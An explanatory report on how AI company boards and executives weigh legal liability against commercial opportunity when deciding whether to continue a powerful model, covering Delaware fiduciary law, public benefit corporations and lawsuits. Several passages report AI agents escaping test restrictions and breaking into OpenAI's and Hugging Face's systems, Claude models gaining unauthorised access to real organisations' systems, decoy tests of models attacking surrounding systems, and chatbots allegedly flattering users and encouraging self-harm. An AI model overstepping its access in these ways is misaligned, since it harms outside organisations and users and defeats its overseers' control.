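# How boards of AI companies weigh liability against opportunity when deciding whether to continue a powerful system

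## The decision to continue, and who takes it

Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train some of the most capable AI models. They repeatedly have to decide whether to continue with a model whose abilities their own staff only partly understand. The board of directors, which also appoints the chief executive, has final legal authority over that decision. The directors, or the executives who act for them, have to weigh the company's possible liability for harm against the revenue, research progress and market position it would lose by stopping.

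The choice is hardest when a model still in development shows signs of a dangerous ability, tests cannot settle how dangerous it is, and delay costs money. OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026, when early tests suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without a person guiding it. *OpenAI tightens controls its new model over cybersecurity risks*, a page from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, quotes a statement in which the company said it could not rule this out. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a company facing a similar choice after it has promised delivery to customers and reserved computing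 capacity. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter.

### What "continue" covers

"Continue" is shorthand for several decisions, which a company takes at different times and often through different people.

The earliest decision is whether to start or enlarge a training run, a continuous, costly computation that produces or improves a model. OpenAI's August statement dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the process strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. During such a run the model may write and execute code or use tools that connect to the internet, so it can do damage before anyone has decided to release it.

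Employees also use unreleased models inside the company, for instance to write code. Testing these models is a form of use too, and has its own risks. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident at OpenAI between May and July 2026, drawing on a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up. During internal training and cybersecurity evaluations, agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves) got around network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No person directed the individual steps, and the agents reached systems outside the company without a release decision.

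A company can offer a model to everyone, offer it with some abilities blocked, or give it only to selected users. OpenAI combined these options for Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model would be available soon, but that only a small group of testers could at first use it for advanced cybersecurity work. Sharma notes that Anthropic has told investors its assessments may lead it to delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use. Restricted releases affect how boards weigh liability against opportunity, because they can bring in part of the revenue while keeping the riskiest ability away from most users.

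A company can also hold a model, which means suspending a training run, an internal use or a release until stated conditions are met. These conditions distinguish a hold from an ordinary delay. Finally, it can abandon the model, giving up the expected income and most of what it spent, though its researchers keep what they learned.

One model can be in several of these states at once. At the start of September 2026, shortly after a two-week pause in some of its training, OpenAI had stopped some work and continued the rest. It was preparing to release Astra and had restarted a large training run, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

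### What the company knows when it decides

Tests can overstate or understate a model's abilities, as the testing of Astra shows. On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the Critical level of cyber ability under its safety framework, a published policy that links abilities to safeguards. By September 1, it had gathered better evidence and concluded that Astra was at that level.

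Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. A perfect score also doesn't show how far the ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well again, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a complete attack on the browser that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the underlying machine.

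The opposite error is to miss an ability the model has. A model that fails a test may pass when somebody else gives it a better combination of tools, instructions and computing time. OpenAI said that Astra's ability depended on the model having the right tools and access. The company measured some of its results with the wider permissions it planned for approved cybersecurity users, not the settings ordinary customers would get. Directors therefore need to know about both the model and how people will set it up.

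Timing adds to the difficulty. Before a training run there is no finished model to test, so the company has to extrapolate from smaller ones. OpenAI did this by running smaller-scale training and evaluations before restarting its largest planned run. Other facts emerge only long after training. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts it already had from its own past evaluations, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. It found three cases, later four, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of real organisations.

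A model's ability to attack systems is also distinct from its tendency to do so. OpenAI placed decoy targets around a set of very hard hacking tasks to test whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of these tests when it ran without its production safeguards. Astra, the more capable of the two, never tried. That is encouraging, but OpenAI cautioned that the figures describe behaviour under test conditions. Anyone deciding whether to continue has to judge how well those conditions represent real use.

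### How authority divides

Like most large American companies, Anthropic is a Delaware corporation. Under section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, its board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the company's charter provides otherwise.

Stockholders normally elect the directors, and holders of a majority of the voting shares can usually remove them. Some major transactions also need stockholders' consent. But stockholders cannot order the company to halt a training run. If they dislike a decision, they can vote for other directors, sell their shares or, in some circumstances, sue. Anthropic's stockholders have less say than usual over who the directors are, because a body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board, according to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that the company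 filed to sell shares to the public.

Directors decide by vote. Unless the company's rules differ, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present can pass a motion. A board of nine can therefore pass a motion with three votes if only five directors attend.

The board may hand most of its powers to a committee, which can consist of a single director. A committee cannot change the company's bylaws or approve matters that the statute reserves for a stockholder vote, but neither limit covers decisions about training or releasing a model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee model safety. OpenAI's arrangement is less usual because its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*,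 reported that the committee had four members and that its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would attend the company's board meetings as an observer without being a director.

Executives have the duties that the bylaws or a board resolution give them, and for AI models these can be very broad. According to Sharma's summary of Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and on the resulting plan to develop or deploy. Staff below executive level can also stop work. When OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish that the alarm is false within 30 minutes, which is too little time to convene a board, OpenAI expects them to pause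 the activity.

### How a decision reaches the board

*In re Caremark Intern. Inc. Derivative Litigation* (Allen, 1996), a ruling of Delaware's Court of Chancery, gives the standard account of why directors see so few of their company's decisions. Allen wrote that most corporate decisions are "not the subject of director attention", because the law requires the board itself to authorise only the most significant acts, such as mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. Allen's examples do not include training runs or product releases, but the list is open-ended, and one could argue that a sufficiently costly or dangerous run is a fundamental change in the business.

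Directors can delegate comfortably because Delaware's statute fully protects those who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. But they must still use their own judgment. *The Delaware Way*, the state's plain-language guide to the law, says directors should review what management tells them critically and "not accept it blindly".

Federal prosecutors alleged that Caremark, a health-care company, had paid doctors in return for patients. Caremark paid about $260 million in fines and settlements, although the government charged no senior officer or director. Allen concluded that directors must at least try in good faith to ensure that the company has an adequate system for bringing such matters to their attention.

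Anthropic's policy requires both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve a model's risk report when the case for proceeding is that the model adds little to the risk that other companies' models already create. How often this happens depends on how heavily the decision must rely on that argument. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes the rule as applying when a decision is based "partly" on the argument, while Sharma, writing in October 2026, describes a decision that relies on it heavily. Far more reports would go to the directors under GovAI's description. Sharma also asks who makes sure that the company obtains the approvals before it proceeds, which is a fair question because management will usually be the first to know that the rule applies. The board's role is less clear under some other rules. Fortune's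 *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, but that commitment does not settle whether directors must vote on a pause.

An alarm can also bring a decision to the board, provided that somebody recognises the alarm. In the Hugging Face case, engineers at OpenAI saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Until then, the warning looked like a minor technical matter that no sensible reporting system would put before directors.

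### What directors owe, and to whom

Directors remain answerable for a company even when they have delegated most of its decisions. Their fiduciary duty is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its stockholders. Care means informing themselves before they decide, and loyalty means putting the company's interests ahead of their own while acting in good faith and within the law.

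Stockholders can enforce this duty through a derivative suit, a lawsuit they bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or officers. In *Caremark*, stockholders argued that the directors had exposed the company to fines and liability by failing to supervise employees. Damages in a derivative suit normally go to the company, since it suffered the loss.

Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026). The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors of these for-profit companies to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives deciding whether to deploy a particular AI system as an example of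 when the company's board may weigh effects on outsiders alongside stockholders' returns.

### Why direct evidence is scarce

Delaware law requires a company officer to record the proceedings of directors' meetings. But companies keep these minutes private, and outsiders generally see them only through a lawsuit or an investigation. Allen could describe what Caremark's managers had told its directors because the litigation had produced numerous documents and three depositions.

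Without a lawsuit, even simple facts are hard to get. When O'Brien asked Kolter whether OpenAI's safety committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, Kolter declined to answer, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. Rosenbacke and colleagues would not accept that answer. They want each developer to name the person who owns a decision, give dates and numbers, and show that somebody has used or tested the power to stop, or else admit that nobody has. Confidentiality has some value, since directors may ask harder questions when they do not expect the press to report them. But that is a weaker reason to withhold whether a committee has ever halted a release or required changes, because disclosing this would reveal little about what anyone said.

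Securities filings are more reliable on formal powers, because a company can be held liable for false statements in them. But they mostly describe procedures, and seldom how directors handled a particular model.

Companies' own announcements have the reverse weakness. OpenAI's pause in training is well documented, and its two statements about Astra give dates, test results and reasons. But the statements use "we" throughout, and OpenAI names no director, committee or executive as having made the decision. The directors may have voted on the pause, or executives may have ordered it and informed them later, so the decision can't be confidently attributed to the board.

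## What the law lets directors weigh, and what it forbids

Delaware law lets directors decide how to weigh liability against opportunity. It mostly regulates how they reach the decision and whose interests they serve, and it forbids them to knowingly break the law. Directors who respect these limits rarely have to pay personally for a decision that goes badly, even when the company pays a great deal.

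### The business judgment rule

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith, with adequate information and without a conflict of interest. According to the State of Delaware, the rule applies even if the decision later proves unwise. A stockholder who sues over a disastrous release must therefore show that the directors failed one of these conditions.

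Directors need the information that is material to the decision, but they do not have to read everything. A court will consider how long they had to study it, how critically they did so and whether they sought expert advice. It will find a breach only if they were grossly negligent, meaning that they departed drastically from what a careful director would do. A court would probably find no breach if the directors deciding on Astra had read the browser-attack results and questioned the safety staff about them, but it might find one if they had approved a release without asking for any test results.

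The rule also depends on most directors having no conflicting interest. If a majority of a developer's directors owned a company that was about to buy early access to a model, a court would generally drop the presumption and require them to prove that the deal was entirely fair. Holding a model back can raise the same problem, for instance if the directors have large investments in a rival that would gain from the delay.

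Otherwise, the rule protects a decision to stop as well as a decision to continue. A court won't recalculate the odds for stockholders who think the board was foolish to give up likely income to avoid a loss that may never happen. Directors of an ordinary company must still aim at long-term value for stockholders, as Greco and Guarnera (2026) explain in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*. The directors could justify stopping by pointing to the lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation that an accident might bring.

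The usual argument for this deference is that it benefits stockholders themselves. In *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011), a Delaware Court of Chancery ruling, Strine wrote that an essential purpose of the rule is to free directors from worrying that a risky decision made in good faith will cost them their personal wealth. Directors with that worry might turn down risks that stockholders, who can spread their money over many companies, would like them to take. The argument is weaker for frontier AI, because some of the people who would be harmed by a bad outcome are not stockholders and get no share of the profits.

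### Excusing directors from damages

Directors of a Delaware company may owe the company no damages even if they were grossly negligent. In 1986, when companies were struggling to insure their directors, Delaware began letting companies add an exculpation clause to their charters. Under section 102(b)(7) of the Delaware General Corporation Law, this clause can remove a director's personal liability to the company or its stockholders for damages. It mainly excuses carelessness, because it cannot excuse disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or a transaction that gave the director an improper personal benefit.

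A charter may also protect senior officers, but not in a suit brought by the company or by stockholders on its behalf (a derivative suit). This matters for AI companies because executives make many of the decisions to continue a system. If a chief executive and a board were equally careless in approving a release that ruined the company, a derivative suit could recover damages from the chief executive but not from the directors.

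The clause doesn't protect the company. People harmed by a model can still sue the developer, and regulators can still fine it. So when directors weigh liability, the money at risk is mostly the company's rather than their own.

### The oversight duty

The business judgment rule covers decisions. When directors never considered a danger, stockholders have to rely on the oversight duty, which began with the *Caremark* ruling and was adopted by Delaware's Supreme Court in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Under the test, which Strine quotes, directors breach the duty if they "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set up a system and then consciously failed to monitor it. Either way, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

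This test is hard to meet, because even gross negligence does not satisfy it. But Meson, a corporate lawyer at a New York investment bank, points out that a plaintiff who meets it has proved disloyalty, so an exculpation clause no longer protects the directors.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made it easier to bring a claim against a board that has no system for monitoring its company's central risk. Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, had sold products that caused a listeria outbreak and killed three people. Its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court did not find the directors liable, but it let the suit proceed even though the plaintiffs had not shown that the directors received a specific warning and ignored it. In Meson's reading, a board cannot leave it to managers to decide what to report about a "mission-critical"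 risk. The Court of Chancery applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety at Boeing in 2021.

Frantz Ward's *Boards, Executives, and the Law* (2026), a law firm's note on AI governance, contrasts two later cases. Judging by them, a flawed oversight system protects directors much better than no system. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company, after hackers used its product to break into customers' systems. Two board committees had received briefings on cybersecurity, but neither had reported to the full board before the attack. In 2025 the court let a claim proceed against the directors of a pharmaceutical company. That board had no committee for compliance with drug regulations and no process for showing directors the regulator's warning letters, while violations accumulated for five years.

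A frontier developer with a working safety committee should therefore be fairly safe from the charge that it had no oversight system. Its directors are at greater risk if they disregard a warning. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, OpenAI's directors could not have consciously ignored a warning that the company's own engineers had not yet understood. But once the directors knew that the company's agents had broken into outside systems, their defence would have been much weaker if they had asked for no changes.

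Directors' liability also depends on whether a risk is legal or purely commercial. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* reads the SolarWinds ruling to mean that Delaware does not hold directors liable for failing to monitor a purely commercial risk, unless they ignored warnings in bad faith or the company broke the law. It advises companies' lawyers to present AI safety to the board as a matter of compliance. California's SB 53 has made that easier by requiring developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. A plaintiff could use a missed report as evidence of bad faith, though it would not by itself prove it.

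All of this extends older cases to AI. As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

### Breaking the law because it pays

Directors may accept a risk that their company will have to pay damages, as every company that sells cars or digs coal does. But they may not choose to break the law, even if the profit would exceed the fine. Delaware lets people form a corporation for "any lawful business", and in Strine's view a director who knowingly causes a company to seek profit through illegal acts is not being loyal to it. Directors who dislike a law can lobby to change it, but until it changes they must try in good faith to make the company comply.

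*Massey* arose from an explosion in April 2010 that killed 29 miners at a West Virginia coal mine. The mine's owner, Massey Energy, had already pleaded guilty to criminal charges over a 2006 fire that killed two miners, and had paid $20 million to settle claims of 4,500 water-pollution violations. Its chief executive had once told mine superintendents to ignore any instruction except to "run coal", even an instruction to build ventilation structures. Strine thought the stockholders had alleged enough to suggest that top managers had knowingly put profit above the law.

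Directors breach their duty of loyalty when they knowingly approve illegal conduct, whatever the size of the possible harm. Suppose a developer could release a model a month early by skipping a safety report that the law requires. The early release would earn $100 million and the penalty would be $1 million. Directors who knew this and approved the plan would breach their duty even if the missing report harmed nobody. They could lawfully approve a release that carried a small chance of an enormous accident, provided they had informed themselves and no law forbade it.

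Cases are harder when the law is unclear, such as when a company honestly doubts whether a reporting rule covers an internal experiment. Because the breach is knowingly breaking the law, directors who took legal advice and adopted a reasonable reading would probably be safe even if a court later disagreed. They would be less safe if the company had a history of violations. Massey's board had set up a safety committee to settle an earlier lawsuit, and some of the company's safety figures had improved. Strine said these facts would deserve careful consideration at trial, but they could not defeat the complaint at the outset when the directors knew of a continuing pattern of violations.

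Such a claim is hard to prove. Strine expected the *Massey* claims to survive a motion to dismiss, but would not predict that the stockholders would win. Independent directors have less to gain than managers from putting profit before compliance, so it is harder to convince a court that they did so intentionally. The stockholders' expert put the company's losses at between $900 million and $1.4 billion, but Strine thought the claims against the directors and officers were worth far less, partly because insurers might refuse to pay for deliberate wrongdoing and even wealthy directors could not cover such a sum.

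### Harm that falls outside the company

A company can also profit lawfully from conduct that harms other people. Economists call this harm a negative externality. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024), another Court of Chancery ruling, gives the example of a factory that switches to a cheaper and dirtier process. The owners keep the extra profit while the neighbours bear most of the pollution. With a powerful AI model, the harm might fall on hospitals that criminals attack with its help.

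James McRitchie, a stockholder in Meta, argued that its directors had a duty to count these costs. Most of Meta's public stockholders were institutions that also owned shares in many other companies, so they would lose overall if Meta made money by damaging the wider economy. McRitchie cited reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to worse body-image problems for one in three teenage girls. In the complaint, he also compared the $5 billion the board said Meta had spent on safety with the $44 billion Meta spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

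Laster dismissed the suit. Directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that company, whatever else those investors own. Managing a company to benefit investors' whole portfolios could also cause harm. If competing companies all cut output and raised prices, people who owned shares in all of them might gain while customers lost. Laster thought regulation was a better remedy for externalities than corporate law, and noted that a company's charter could give its directors different duties.

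The ruling still leaves directors considerable discretion. Laster wrote that they "can and should" consider effects on society when deciding what will promote the company's long-term value, because a company that becomes a pariah will not keep its value. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that the opinion's broad wording casts doubt on the settled rule that boards may choose to limit the harm their companies cause to others, even though nobody can compel them to.

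In most cases the doubt will make little difference, because directors can nearly always connect a serious accident to the company's own future. That connection is weakest when victims could not trace the harm to the model, or when the harm would come long after the profits. The board of an ordinary corporation would expose itself to a lawsuit if it held back a model in those circumstances and recorded that it expected the decision to leave stockholders permanently worse off.

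### What a public benefit corporation changes

Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance stockholders' financial interests against other interests, so they can openly withhold a model to protect outsiders without having to show that stockholders benefit. But the statute does not specify how much weight each interest gets, so the same directors could conclude that a model's value to medical research outweighs its risks, and release it.

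Section 365(b) of the Delaware Code protects directors in both cases. A director who is informed and disinterested satisfies the fiduciary duties unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", and very few decisions are that bad. Owning the company's stock does not on its own give directors a conflict of interest when they strike the balance. If directors without a conflict fail to strike it properly, that does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for purposes of exculpation, unless the charter provides otherwise. A charter can also change what directors may consider, as OpenAI's does for safety decisions.

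In July 2026, the Court of Chancery applied section 365(b) in *Drakes Landing*, a ruling that Greco and Guarnera analyse. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation, was running short of cash and risked breaching its loan terms. A committee of independent directors accepted a rescue that let two existing lenders raise their combined stake from about 25 per cent to nearly 85 per cent. Other stockholders sued. In an ordinary company, directors who transfer control this way must seek the highest value reasonably available for stockholders, and courts examine whether they acted reasonably.

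The court held that directors of a public benefit corporation have no duty to pursue the highest price to the exclusion of other interests. They "can and must balance" all the interests the statute names, as the law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) put it. The court dismissed the suit under section 365(b) because the plaintiffs conceded that the committee was disinterested and challenged only its search for a better offer, not how it balanced the other interests. The court left open whether it might examine that balance more closely in another sale of control. A decision to hold an AI model involves no sale, so directors could expect at least as much protection there, although no court has yet confirmed this.

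The public cannot enforce the balance under the statute. Directors owe no duty to outsiders on account of their interests, so a hospital that suffered an attack could not sue them for striking the balance badly. Only stockholders can sue, and under section 367 they must hold, alone or together, at least 2 per cent of the company's shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million if that is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, a listing would therefore cut the stake needed to sue from $20 billion to $2 million, which many ordinary investment funds could hold.

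At least every two years, the company must send those stockholders a statement of its public-benefit objectives, the standards it uses to measure progress, and the results. It doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it.

### An uncertain warning: the TEPCO directors

Directors of AI companies may receive an alarming but uncertain warning, such as OpenAI's early finding that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability in Astra. Judges in a long Japanese lawsuit differed sharply over how to treat such a warning.

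In 2008, engineers working for Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) estimated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. The estimate was based on a 2002 government earthquake forecast, and experts disagreed about how reliable that forecast was. TEPCO asked a society of civil engineers to study the question further and kept the plant running without building new defences against a wave of that size. In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the site and three reactors melted down.

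Stockholders sued on the company's behalf. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about 13 trillion yen, or almost $100 billion. The court considered the forecast credible and held that the executives should have acted on it, for example by making important buildings watertight. The Tokyo High Court reversed the award in June 2025, finding that the forecast had not given them good enough grounds to foresee the disaster. The stockholders' side said it would appeal to the Supreme Court.

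The two courts judged the same estimate, and their rulings differed by 13 trillion yen. No board could have put a sensible figure on its members' personal liability beforehand. The first award was also far more than any individual could pay, so it could hardly have worked as compensation.

TEPCO's executives would have been safer in Delaware, where an exculpation clause would normally excuse directors from damages for the carelessness the district court found. A plaintiff there would have to prove that they knew they were neglecting their duty. Their request for further study would count in their favour, though less so if they had used the study as an excuse for delay. A board that holds back a model while its staff run better tests is in a stronger position than TEPCO was, because it does not leave the danger in place while it waits.

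### Whether AI calls for a stricter duty

Some lawyers think these standards are too loose for AI. Helleringer and Möslein, whose work Stanford Law School discusses, propose an "AI judgment rule". They argue that as AI tools for analysis and monitoring improve, directors who decide without using them may no longer count as reasonably informed. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, worry instead that directors will rely too heavily on systems they do not understand. Courts defer to directors because the judgment is the directors' own, and that reason no longer holds if a machine has in effect made the decision. Under their standard of "AI due care", directors would be expected to understand the technology and try to anticipate its risks. They present this as a stricter reading of existing duties, not a new duty.

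Stanford Law School goes further on systems that rewrite their own code or training procedures with little human approval. If a company switches off permanent logs to make such a system faster, nobody can reconstruct what the system did. Stanford Law School argues that the company has then chosen to save money rather than keep oversight, which makes bad faith easier to argue. This is only partly convincing, because a company can deliberately save money without its directors knowingly neglecting a duty. The school also accepts that a failure of governance is not enough. A plaintiff would need evidence that someone had told the directors the design would make the system impossible to monitor, and that they went ahead without requiring adequate reports.

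The main reply is that existing duties already cover these cases. Law professor Pierluigi Matera argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that AI changes how directors prove their good faith but leaves the *Caremark* standard as it was. Directors need not understand how a model operates internally, but they should check that any AI system they rely on for monitoring still works. A sudden fall in alerts, for example, may mean that the system has stopped detecting problems. In *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, Ahern (2026) likewise considers the duty to act in a company's best interests flexible enough for AI, but concedes that it is rarely enforced. Rare enforcement weakens the reply, because it gives directors little reason to change their behaviour.

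Most of this debate concerns companies that use AI. Ahern expressly excludes developers, and Montagnani and Passador write about corporate users. The case for strictness is stronger for a frontier developer, whose mistakes can injure people who never dealt with it. But a stricter duty of care would change little on its own in Delaware, because exculpation clauses would still excuse directors from damages for breaching it. Reformers would have to narrow those clauses, make directors liable for oversight failures short of bad faith, or let injured outsiders sue.

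Any of these changes would give directors a personal reason to be cautious, and might also deter able people from joining the boards that most need them. The changes would make directors more afraid of continuing a system than of stopping it, because a reckless release leaves victims and financial losses, while the harm from an unnecessary pause is very hard to prove.

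## Estimating the company's legal exposure

Directors seldom have to pay personally, so they mostly weigh the company's liability. Before the board votes on whether to continue with a model, the company's lawyers can estimate the company's expected liability. They multiply the probability of each harm the model might cause by what the company would have to pay for it, then add up the results. No frontier developer has published such an estimate, but the law and pending lawsuits show what it would include.

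The amount a company pays can be much less than the harm it causes. Some victims never sue, others cannot prove their case, and the law leaves some losses uncompensated. In 2019, for instance, California's Supreme Court ruled that businesses near a huge gas leak could not recover lost income in negligence, because the leak had not injured anyone at those businesses or damaged their property. Shops that lost a week's trade because criminals used a model to shut down a payment network could face the same obstacle.

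### Negligence

A person suing the company for negligence must prove that it owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would, and that this caused their injury.

Following industry custom does not always protect a company from a finding of negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case over a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats lacked one, but the court still found a breach, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo lost. Suppose two more weeks of testing would cost a developer $50 million and remove a 1 per cent chance of an accident costing other people $10 billion. The testing would prevent an expected loss of $100 million, so a court could find the developer negligent for skipping it, even if every competitor would have skipped it too. But if the chance were 0.1 per cent, the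 testing would cost five times the expected loss it prevented. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities well enough to tell the two cases apart.

Kierans and colleagues think voluntary standards can help courts decide what care is reasonable. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that developers plan how to halt a system that poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues argue that a developer without such a plan breaches its duty of care and is liable for any damage that follows. This seems too strong. A court could treat the standard as evidence of reasonable care, but the claimant would still have to show that a plan would have prevented the injury.

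Causation is often the hardest element to prove. Kierans and colleagues note that in hospitals, where doctors review an AI system's advice, courts struggle to tell a doctor's error from a malfunction. Causation is harder still to prove when the immediate cause is a crime. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. It has also invoked free speech, but Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a woman whose husband died in the attack disputes that defense.

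The better a company tests its system, the harder it is to argue that it could not have foreseen a harm. OpenAI's experts watched Astra build a complete attack on a hardened browser, so the company could hardly claim that it couldn't foresee a customer using Astra for a similar attack. It could still argue that its safeguards were reasonable, or that the attacker would have succeeded without Astra.

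### Product liability and the chatbot death suits

Under strict product liability, a claimant must prove that a product had a defective design or inadequate warnings and that this caused the injury, but not that the company was careless. In California, once the claimant shows that a model's design caused the injury, the company may have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This can help claimants who have no access to the inside of the model.

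Strict liability applies to products but generally not to services, and courts have only begun to decide which a chatbot is. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over the death of a 14-year-old, a federal judge in Florida treated the companion app Character.AI as a product for claims about its design. The judge let the case proceed, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury or an appeals court could consider the question.

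The largest group of cases is against OpenAI. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve of them, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. One judge handles the preliminary stages of the coordinated cases, so a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product would affect all of them.

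*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that had already helped bring a dozen complaints, filed four more with other lawyers on October 14. The organisation expects them to join the coordinated proceeding. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* appeared on December 1, 2026, it was still unclear whether OpenAI would be held legally responsible for such deaths.

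One death can lead to suits in several courts. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former tech worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, in August 2025 and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI in California state court. About three weeks later, his estate joined in bringing a separate federal suit, alleging that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that his mother was spying on him. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI failed to stop the federal suit. The company therefore has to defend two cases over the same events and could get different rulings on the same legal question.

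These claimants have an unusual advantage because chatbot conversations leave a written record. Habib's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions. But the family still has to prove that what the model wrote made a difference, and the company can point to an earlier illness or other influences. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a case in which causation may be simpler. A woman's parents say that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. If she followed it, doctors can testify about the effects of the smaller doses.

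Claimants also have to identify the defect, which is hard because nobody can point to a faulty line of code in a language model, and the same question may produce a safe answer one day and a dangerous one the next. But they can compare versions. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025), plaintiffs say that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, or too ready to agree with users and flatter them. A less sycophantic version that was equally useful would be good evidence that a safer design was possible.

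### When a model enters other people's systems

A model that breaks into a computer system can harm people who never used the model or agreed to its terms. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. On September 29, a non-profit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the incident.

LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law, which forbids knowingly accessing a system, or causing someone else to access it, without permission. OpenAI did not tell its agents to attack Hugging Face, so the dispute is largely about the word "knowingly". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports LASST's argument that employees or officers either knew about the access or deliberately avoided finding out. LASST also says OpenAI had switched off its agents'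 cyber safeguards and given them tasks they could not solve in the intended way. According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the suit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control. OpenAI's best defense may be that its engineers saw some of the traffic in May but did not understand it until July.

OpenAI, which a nonprofit has sued over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, cannot defend itself by saying that the agents acted on their own. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which since January 2026 has denied that defence to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. A company can still raise other defences, such as disputing what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

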